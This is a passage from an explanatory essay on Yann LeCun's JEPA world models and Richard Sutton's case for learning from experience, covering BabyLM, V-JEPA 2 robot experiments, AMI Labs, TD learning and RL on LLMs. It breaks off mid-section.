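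LeCun's favourite comparison depends on the same connection. He contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems that fail after millions of hours of simulated practice. When people object that the teenager has background knowledge, he agrees and says the real puzzle is how the teenager got it. But then the training set includes the teenager's earlier experience as well as the 20 hours of lessons. A 17-year-old has been awake for something like 90,000 hours, which at 2 MB a second is over 600 TB. The driving lessons are closer to the short further training that developers give a pretrained network, so the fair comparison is with a network that has already learned a lot about roads.

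LeCun illustrates the point with a cliff. A driver knows that turning the wheel towards the edge would end badly, whereas a reinforcement learner with no model of the world would have to fall off thousands of times to find out. This is a good argument against learning everything by trial and error, but a poor one against LLMs, because their training data includes text about cliffs. The comparison with human drivers is also somewhat uneven. LeCun complains on his slide that "unlimited Level-5" driving, meaning a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, doesn't exist, but few people would expect that of a teenager after 20 hours of practice.

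### What small language models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small, and may choose their own text. Less than a third of the corpus that the organisers supplied for 2025 is the sort of language a toddler hears. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), it has about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and the rest is recorded conversation.

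Many of the tests give the model two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model scores a point if it gives the correct one a higher probability, and it doesn't have to write anything. Other tests describe objects going in and out of numbered boxes and check whether the model can track what each box contains. One covers the past tense of invented verbs (is it "veeded", "ved" or "vode"?) and compares the model's preferences with people's.

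The first round drew more than 30 entries, and the best of them outscored leading LLMs on tests of grammar, language understanding and linguistic generalisation. A model can therefore learn much of grammar from about as much text as a human encounters, even without visual input. Wilcox (2025) draws much the same conclusion but adds that the models don't yet learn by cognitively plausible means. Many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which imitates the order in which children encounter language, but the results have mostly been disappointing. A researcher whose group took part in 2024 is a little more hopeful, in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), that hints from human learning can help.

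In 2024, models that went over the text more times also tended to do better. The organisers thought that hundreds of passes had little to do with childhood, so from 2025 they allowed only about ten, or a billion words of exposure on the Strict track. The strongest entries in 2025 changed the training objective or the architecture. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the model that won the language tasks on Strict-Small learns by filling in hidden words, and it changes which words it hides as training goes on.

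Charpentier and colleagues also found that models of this size couldn't reliably pick up a task from a prompt, which is how they had wanted to test them, without extra training for each task. Earlier research suggests that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A ten-year-old can follow the rules of a new game after one explanation. Small models trained on about as many words as a child encounters can match much of a child's grammar, but not this more general ability to learn a task from instructions, which is what made LLMs useful.

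BabyLM has also tested whether pictures reduce the need for words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a corpus that pairs images with text, and the 2025 version had 2.9 million images. No multimodal entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that none did in 2025 either. These results count against the joined-up hypothesis but don't refute it, because the baselines also used images, few teams entered, and captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees. Some models that learned from a teacher model's feedback were good, but none outperformed those on the Strict track.

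For 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop is scheduled for late October in Budapest, so the 2025 results are the latest complete set.

### One child's head camera

In a more faithful test, published in *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Training made the network's representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they didn't.

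The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames, one of which showed the right object. Across 22 words, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. On clean photographs of objects from outside the child's home, the small network's accuracy fell to about 35%, still above chance.

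Sixty-one hours is less than half a percent of LeCun's 16,000 hours. A fairly ordinary network still learned some nouns from that footage, which suggests that the learning method isn't hopeless and that learning those nouns doesn't require innate knowledge. In related work from the same university, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained image models on up to 200 hours of children's footage. The best model reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

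Neither study goes far enough to support LeCun's argument, because recognising a ball is different from knowing where it will roll. Vong's network also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from a stream of sound, and it benefited from the child's choices about what to look at.

### The object on the table

LeCun once made a prediction specific enough to test. In the January 2022 interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which obviously moves the object too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this".

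By 2023, people were putting LeCun's question to ChatGPT and getting the answer that the object would move with the table. GPT-3.5 is the relevant version because later models also trained on images and could have trained on the transcript of LeCun's interview. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5's training data, four months before the interview, so that model is unlikely to have learned the answer from the transcript.

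As a prediction about the output of text-only models, this one soon failed. LeCun had compared LLMs to Cyc, a decades-long effort to write down common sense one fact at a time. The missing sentence would have been a problem for Cyc, but an LLM doesn't need it. Books often describe trays, carts and ships' cabins whose contents move with them, and learning this pattern helps a model predict such passages.

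A right answer is weaker evidence of understanding. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes models that accurately predict legal moves in the board game Othello but do badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. A model might likewise give the right sentence about the table without tracking friction or weight. Researchers testing GPT-4-era models in a simple simulated environment found that the models had relevant information about single objects but failed to combine it when asked to move and place things.

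By March 2024, LeCun had retreated to saying that there were probably more complex scenarios that an LLM "may never have encountered" and might not be able to judge. This claim is more plausible than his earlier "never" and much harder to refute. A fairer version of his test would vary the details by using a marble instead of a book, wetting the tabletop, or pushing the table so suddenly that the object stays behind and falls to the floor.

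## What would LeCun's world models do, and what have they done so far?

LeCun (2022) described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, five months before ChatGPT came out. He wanted a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it and chooses its actions by imagining what each would lead to. It is a position paper with no experiments, and he says almost all of its ideas came from other people; his contribution was to fit them together.

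The central part of LeCun's design is a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Control engineers have planned with models of this kind since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. They usually wrote the equations themselves, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn them.

### Planning with a world model

The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state, $s_0$, from cameras and other sensors. The world model predicts how that state will change. The cost module scores any state, real or imagined, with higher scores for states that are worse for the agent. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task.

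Part of the cost is hard-wired, and learning can't alter it. For a robot, this part might cover damage, a low battery or a failure to stay upright. The rest comes from a "critic", a network that learns to predict the future hard-wired cost, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end.

Suppose a robot has to move a full cup from a table to a shelf. One planning step goes like this:

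1. Perception encodes the scene as $s_0$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, perhaps a quick lift and a swing to the right.
3. The world model works out the consequences one at a time, $s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$.
4. The cost module adds up the cost of the predicted states, $F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$. If the quick swing leads to water on the floor, $F$ is high.
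5. The system calculates how a small change in each action would alter $F$, changes the actions to lower it, and goes back to the third step until $F$ stops falling.
6. The robot carries out the first action only, looks at the result, and plans again.

The robot can thus discover in simulation that a plan would spill the water, before it acts. The fifth step is the search that LeCun says LLMs lack. The search uses calculus, which is possible because every module is differentiable, but he allows for other methods where small changes in an action have abrupt effects.

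Planning this way is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a second network that learns to copy the planner's choices. The agent can then act without planning, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it.

Longer tasks need a hierarchy of models. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and pour batter into a pan, but not the path of the cook's hands more than a moment ahead. A high-level model would plan the recipe, and each stage would become a goal for a lower-level model that plans the movements.

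Meta AI admitted that much was still undefined, including how to train the critic and how to build the configurator. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the design has no proper place for facts. Facts can be stored in the world model's parameters, where changing one means retraining, or in a short-term memory that the system clears. A household robot, for example, would need somewhere to keep the fact that its owner is allergic to nuts. The criticism is fair, though the paper concedes that LeCun was mainly proposing a way to learn.

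### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's world model would not predict future video frames. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that a network that must predict a single future does best, on average, by predicting the mean of all the likely ones. If a pedestrian might step left or right off a kerb, the mean picture shows two half-transparent pedestrians. An LLM avoids this problem by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, but a video has too many possible next frames to list.

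LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns a piece of input $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation. Another does the same for a related piece $y$, such as the next part of a video. A predictor then predicts the second representation from the first, and training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual representations. Because the network doesn't have to reproduce $y$ itself, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the leaves on roadside trees. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking the position of each molecule.

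The network can reduce its loss to zero without learning anything if both encoders produce the same output for every input, because the predictor is then always right. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways of preventing it.

Contrastive methods also train the network on pairs that don't belong together, pushing their representations apart. This takes an impractical number of pairs when the representations are long. VICReg, the method LeCun favoured in 2022, penalises the encoder if any number in the representation varies too little from one input to the next. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by copying one useful number into every position, so VICReg also penalises correlation between positions.

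The JEPAs that Meta built for video use a cheaper trick. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, the loss is

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

where $y$ is a clip, $x$ is the same clip with patches missing, and $\Delta$ marks where the missing patches were. The parameters $\bar\theta$ of the second encoder are a slow-moving average of those of the first, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training doesn't adjust the second encoder directly. Collapse would still bring this loss to zero. In practice training doesn't end up there, but the formula doesn't forbid it.

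In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed LeJEPA to remove such tricks. It penalises representations that don't together form a round Gaussian cloud, which collapsed representations can't do. A large network trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet with its encoder frozen, a respectable score but not a record. LeJEPA's appeal was simpler and more stable training. *LeWorldModel* (2026) aims for the same stability in a world model that learns from pixels in a single stage.

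The loss above leaves out one part of the 2022 proposal. LeCun wanted the predictor to have an extra variable that could be changed to produce a range of possible futures, and he called the representation of uncertainty one of the two essential questions for the design. V-JEPA 2 predicts only one future, so if its encoder hasn't removed everything uncertain, the averaging problem returns but is harder to see.

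### The rivals that generate pictures

Most other world models can show what they predict. Google DeepMind's Genie generates a world that a user can move around in, and Nvidia's Cosmos generates video. DreamerV3, which trains agents inside a learned simulation, is closer to LeCun's design because it predicts compact states. A JEPA has no decoder, but according to *ARYA* (2026), DreamerV3 has one that turns those states back into observations, so the states have to retain enough detail to redraw the scene.

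The argument about blurred averages doesn't really apply to newer generators such as Cosmos, a diffusion model that refines noise into one sharp possibility and can produce a different one next time. LeCun's better argument now is that generators waste computation on details such as individual blades of grass, and that a planner that has to generate a video for each action it evaluates will be very slow.

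His own approach has a different risk. A JEPA's encoder discards detail before anyone has set a task, so it may discard details the task needs. For example, it may drop a flickering warning light because the flicker is unpredictable, even if the light is the most important thing in the room. In the 2022 design, the configurator was supposed to handle this by preparing perception for the task, but it was one of the modules nobody had worked out how to build.

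### Results on photographs and video

Meta's first JEPA for images, I-JEPA, learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of photographs. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) reports that it classified 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly after further training. MAE, a method that fills in missing pixels, did slightly better at 87.8%, but it took 1,600 passes over its data, compared with 300 for I-JEPA.

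V-JEPA extended this to video in 2024. The usual test freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on top of it, which shows what the representation already contains. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that V-JEPA beat the other methods in its comparison by 6 points on Something-Something v2, a set of clips in which people push, drop or cover things and the label depends on the movement. With the encoder frozen, V-JEPA also beat pixel prediction more generally. When training adjusted the whole network, the two approaches performed about equally, though V-JEPA again needed less training.

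V-JEPA 2 followed in June 2025, with up to a billion parameters and trained on over a million hours of video. It scored 77.3% on the Something-Something v2 benchmark. In the same paper, the original V-JEPA scored 74.3%, and the best video encoder from another group that the researchers tested themselves scored 69.7%. V-JEPA 2 was weaker on tasks that depend on appearance, scoring 85.1% on ImageNet against 88.0% for SigLIP2, an encoder trained on captioned images. It was also tested on predicting what a cook would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, up from a previous record of 27.6%. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

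These results are good, but the choice of data helped somewhat. The pretraining set included Something-Something v2's own training clips, and the researchers picked YouTube scenes that resembled several of the benchmarks, though they kept the test videos out. Going from 2 million videos to 22 million raised the average score on six tasks by only one point.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. Measured in hours, at least, its training included enough of the visual data he says LLMs lack, but it still can't do what a four-year-old can. Children can also move around and touch things, which may explain the gap. But an argument that children learn more from less data would apply to LeCun's own models too.

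Work since then has mostly been on a smaller scale. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that links vision and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* says that it matches the best 2-billion-parameter models of its type with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, but adds that matching them is no great feat. *MJEPA* (2026) adds sound and reports that learning from matching sound and pictures improves the video representation. Without sound, the model scored 69.8% on Something-Something v2, almost the same as the 69.5% the paper gives for a V-JEPA of the same size. A full training run for *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) takes about 55 hours on one graphics card, and its tests include recognising flowers, food and pets. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) summed up a batch of preprints from LeCun's circle as vindicating the JEPA training target while showing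 that current models "stay brittle".

### The robot arm

None of those tests involves planning. To build a model for planning, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. Nobody had labelled the clips or marked which attempts succeeded. The new model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model in LeCun's full sense because it predicts the effects of actions.

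The researchers then ran it on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The goal was a photograph, and the cost of an action was the distance between the representation the model predicted and that of the photograph:

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the current camera image and $s$ is the position of the gripper. The planner searched by sampling instead of calculus. It tried 800 random actions, kept the best, drew new ones near them, and repeated this ten times. The arm then moved by at most about 13 cm, and the planner searched again.

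The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns to imitate human operators. The researchers had trained Octo further on all of the same robot dataset. Each figure is an average of ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
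| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive for a model that had never seen these rooms or trained on these tasks. But the samples are small, and 13 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Oddly, the arm also succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing involves grasping. The placing task came with more goal photographs, which may have helped.

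The main reservation about the experiment is that the robot relied on those photographs. To move an object, the robot got one picture of the object in its grip, another of it near its destination and a third of it in place, and it switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done the high-level planning. In the timed tests, the planner looked only one action ahead. The researchers write that picking and placing without intermediate pictures would require planning further ahead, and that the model isn't yet capable of this. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

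The paper attributes the short horizon partly to errors that accumulate when the model feeds its own predictions back in. LeCun makes the same criticism of LLMs, and his world model is also autoregressive. Replanning after every action limits this error if the robot can observe the real world again before its next move, but it doesn't help with a plan that has to be right several steps ahead.

The experiment did support his argument about waste. The researchers also adapted Cosmos to serve as the world model for the same arm. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, but it took four minutes to choose each action, so picking up and placing one object would have taken over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action while considering ten times as many candidates. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%,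 while Cosmos never placed either. Both grasped the box in 20% of attempts. The researchers had a rival model and were apparently the first to try controlling a robot with Cosmos, so Nvidia might well have got better results from it.

Meta's systems include the perception module, a short-range world model and a simple planner, but not the configurator, the hard-wired drives, the critic or the hierarchy. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about a video only after the researchers connected it to an LLM.

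### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the Paris-based company AMI Labs. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. According to LeMagIT, the founders had sought €500 million in December and raised nearly twice that, though the company had no product or research result of its own. Jeff Bezos's investment firm co-led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures took part. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre Lebrun, who co-founded the medical start-up Nabla, runs the company.

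The company's name reflects LeCun's dislike of the term AGI. He told Manyika that human intelligence isn't general at all, and that by "advanced machine intelligence" he means intelligence of the kind found in animals and people, not necessarily at human level. The business plan is more modest still. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics as target industries, with a "universal world model" to follow at an unspecified date. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* says research will come first and commercial partners later. It also reports a softer line since the launch, in which world models complement LLMs, although LeCun's own speeches haven't softened much.

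As far as public reports show, AMI Labs had released no product and no benchmark result for a model of its own by early October 2026. That month, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* described AMI's JEPA models as under development. World Labs, a competitor that generates 3D scenes, already had a product for designers and architects when AMI launched. AMI had existed for only seven months, a short time for a research company, so it is too early to count the lack of releases as a failure.

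In September, AMI Labs was a leading example of secrecy among world model companies, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. That secrecy fits poorly with LeCun's long-held view that unpublished work isn't research, because "you can fool yourself".

### His forecasts, and what would fulfil them

LeCun has put dates on his own approach at least four times.

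| Date of forecast | What he expects | Due |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | To know whether the path to animal-level intelligence is a good one | Late 2030 to late 2031 |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm of AI architectures | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2026 | "At the very best", to be convinced of a good path to human intelligence | April 2031 |
| 2026 | Industry recognition of the paradigm shift | Early 2027 |

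LeCun made the 2024 forecast in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), on the condition that present theories work and no big obstacle turns up. He added that, with luck, human-level intelligence might follow "within the decade". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports the more cautious version he gave in April 2026. The date hardly changed between the two, which is to his credit, but in both he promises no more than a feeling of being on the right track, so it would be hard to prove him wrong in 2031.

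LeCun made a firmer forecast at Davos in January 2025. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that, if Meta's plan succeeded on the timetable he hoped for, systems that had learned how the world works by observing it would have "some level of common sense" within three to five years. He also suggested that nobody in their right mind would then use LLMs as the central component of an AI system.

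A fair test of the technical half of the forecast could start from what V-JEPA 2-AC couldn't do. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be given one goal and no intermediate pictures, and would have to work out the steps itself using a model that predicts representations. If it succeeded nine times in ten on tasks nobody had trained it for, LeCun would have shown that his method plans. An outside group should be able to repeat the result. Even a very good robot would not settle the rest of the forecast, which requires developers to stop building their main systems around LLMs.

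The forecast for early 2027 is the next to fall due and the least well documented. It appears in a one-line description of LeCun's podcast interview with the investor Jacob Effron, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reproduces. The description may leave out some of his qualifications, and the word "recognize" is vague. If the large laboratories put more money into world models next year, LeCun could claim that they had come to agree with him. But if those models generate video, as Genie and Cosmos do, the industry will have chosen the approach he says doesn't work. The forecast would count as a success for JEPA only if at least one leading developer made a non-generative world model the core of its main system.

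## Why does Sutton want learning from experience in place of imitation?

LeCun's world models would learn mostly by watching, but Richard Sutton wants a machine that acts from the start, because he thinks it can learn what is true only by trying things and seeing what happens. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, made his fullest case against LLMs in September 2025 in Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, where he and Patel disagreed about nearly everything.

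### Three complaints about imitation

Sutton's first complaint is that an LLM predicts what a person would say, whereas a world model predicts what will happen. Patel objected that an LLM can predict how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that this isn't a real prediction, because the network doesn't change if the user says something else. Patel then pointed out that training on the next token consists of predicting and correcting. But Sutton considers the next token an action, meaning what the model should output, which is different from the world's response to that action.

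His description fits a chatbot in use better than it fits pretraining. In pretraining, a network has to predict the second speaker's replies as well as the first speaker's questions, and the results of an experiment as well as its design. But it can't choose which experiment to run. Doctors tend to give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, so in hospital records the people who took it may die more often. A network could predict those deaths accurately and still be wrong about what the drug does. A researcher who gave the drug to patients at random would find out its effect. Text includes reports of such trials, but only trials that people have already run.

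Sutton's second complaint is that an LLM has no goal. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he says predicting tokens doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong, so the system has no basis for choosing which outputs to keep. In June 2026, he said that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

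The objection that LLMs have no goals holds for a network fresh from pretraining. Patel asked about models that were then trained with RL on mathematics and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case, more like planning with known rules than like learning how the physical world behaves. This narrows the objection to the claim that LLMs have goals only where somebody can check the answer.

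The third complaint is that an LLM stops learning when its developers release it. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed connect this with what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other minds as complicated as the agent's own, so no amount of preparation can cover the particular clients, colleagues and machines it will meet. (Hassabis also counts this as a gap, and a later section takes it up.)

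All three reasons rest on the view that animals don't learn from examples of the right actions. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a June 2025 talk in which Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling about and examining toys. Nobody gives the infant examples of the right muscle movements. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, Javed says that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out.

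That is a good argument about bodies, but it doesn't apply to text. An LLM receives the word "Paris" in the same form it has to produce, so it can learn by copying where an infant can't. Patel's counterexample was seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He may be right, but most definitions of AGI concern what people can do and squirrels can't, and people teach each other much of that in words.

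### Are LLMs an example of the Bitter Lesson?

Sutton's opposition to LLMs surprises many people because they know him for *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay in which he seems to predict them. In it, he reviewed 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a simpler method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes these programs. In chess, deep search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The methods that succeeded in Go were search and self-play, and in speech recognition and vision they were statistics and then deep learning.

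Developers of LLMs took this as advice to enlarge their networks. Sutton told Patel that LLMs use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. By 2026 he was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example. He told Sequoia that they scaled superbly until the supply of text began to limit them. He doesn't think synthetic data will help, because people have to decide which of it is good and because a program that generates it is tiny compared with the world.

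The essay supports Sutton less than he suggests. In it he warns mostly against knowledge that researchers write in by hand, such as the shape of the vocal tract or a list of edges to look for in a picture. LLM developers write in very little of this. The speech and vision systems that he counted as winners also depended on human data, since they learned from recordings and photographs that people had transcribed or labelled. His best evidence is the essay's ending, where he asks for agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. He also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one period of history and needn't apply to the next 70 years.

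### The agent Sutton would build

Sutton's agent runs a loop of sensation, action and reward for as long as it exists, and learns to act in ways that increase its reward. Its policy chooses what to do, its value function estimates how well things are going, its perception component works out the current situation, and its transition model predicts what each action would lead to. LeCun's design has a counterpart for each of these four parts (his critic is a value function), so the two men's views are more alike than their slogans suggest. They differ mainly in how much the agent must learn by acting.

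The value function allows an agent to learn from a reward that may be years away. Sutton's method for training it is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the agent makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far each estimate moves and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The bracket is the TD error, which measures how much better or worse things look one step later.

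Suppose the reward in chess is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let every position start with an estimated value of 0.5. In three games in a row, a player in position A captures a piece, which leads to position B, and then wins from B.

| Game | TD error on reaching B | New V(A) | TD error on winning | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
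| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

In the first game, the capture earns no credit because B looks no better than A until the win. In the second game, the player learns something as soon as it reaches B, before the game ends. The same error adjusts the policy, so the capture becomes more likely next time. Sutton thinks a person building a company over ten years learns this way, from signs that success has become more likely.

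Sutton's plan for building a general agent is the Alberta Plan of 2022, which has twelve steps. He considers the second, continual deep learning, almost the most important because it would let the agent keep its model of the world up to date. Ordinary training tends to overwrite old knowledge when a network learns from one new example at a time. To prevent this, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change, and continually adding new random units, as in continual backpropagation, an algorithm his group published in *Nature*.

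The later steps concern abstraction. Sutton's architecture is called OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge" (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). An option is a course of action that extends over time, such as flying to another city. The agent would invent its own options, learn what each leads to, and plan with those instead of with single muscle movements. Sutton wasn't quite right when he told Sequoia, with some hesitation, that the field had no example of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games, and Meta's robot arm did it over a short range. Javed's claim that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered for itself is easier to defend.

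### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) turned these ideas into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. He and Sutton divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when RL agents mastered games, and an era of human data, when LLMs became general but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They admit that RL agents never got from games with exact rules to open-ended problems in the real world.

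"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes four changes. Agents should learn from one continuous stream of experience, so that they can still use what they learned months earlier. They should interact with the world through sensors, software and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Their rewards should come from the consequences of their actions, and they should be free to reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

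The argument about rewards is the most important. When an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the system can't learn to produce recipes better than the expert can recognise. If people eat the cake and say whether they enjoyed it, that ceiling disappears. The same goes for resting heart rate, exam results or the strength of a new material. No single measurement captures what people want, so a user would state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn it into a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then correct the combination over time. (What could go wrong with such rewards belongs to the section on misalignment.)

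That network has to capture what people mean by fitness, and the obvious way to build it is to start from a network trained on a great deal of human text. Silver and Sutton don't seem to object to this. They suggest that an agent might use an LLM's computations to choose actions while it plans, and they count LLMs trained with RL among the signs that the new era has begun. Sutton was much less favorable to LLMs when he spoke to Patel five months later.

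### Pretraining as a starting point

Most people who disagree with Sutton accept that future systems will learn from experience, but think an LLM is a good starting point. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but got civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. His better argument is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Developers have used it to produce gold-medal mathematics and working software, but only with networks that had already learned from human text. He also notes that AlphaGo, which started from human games, was superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without any, was better.

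Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar reply in October 2025. In a passage that MarketNews reposted, he agrees that animals hardly use supervised learning, but says they start with what evolution gave them. Because nobody is going to rerun evolution, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from scratch. In an interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says the results are more like ghosts than animals, because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet.

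According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA. That is 20,000 times less than the 60 terabytes of text in LeCun's estimate. So little space leaves little room for stored knowledge, so evolution probably passes on something closer to a method of learning, which is what Sutton wants to build.

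Sutton gave Patel two answers. The first was that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and an LLM's framework has no truth to guess at. This argument fails once RL supplies a goal, because the pretrained network then amounts to a first guess at which answers will earn the reward. The second was that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He suggested, while saying he was speculating, that this happens because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach. His second answer may be a sound warning about how laboratories behave, but it isn't a technical reason why an LLM can't be the starting point.

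By 2026 Sutton had softened his position. He told Sequoia that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said that developers may pretrain as much as they like if the network keeps learning afterwards. They still don't think anyone can convert an existing LLM, because their algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning, but Javed agreed that the algorithms could train a new foundation model. That brings them closer to claim (b), that LLMs with additions are not enough, than to claim (c), that LLMs will have no place in the final system.

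### What reinforcement learning adds to an LLM

The clearest experiment on this question is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied RL to a pretrained network without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward came from automatic checks, plus a small incentive for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Researchers call this method RL from verifiable rewards.

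For each question the model writes a group of answers, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

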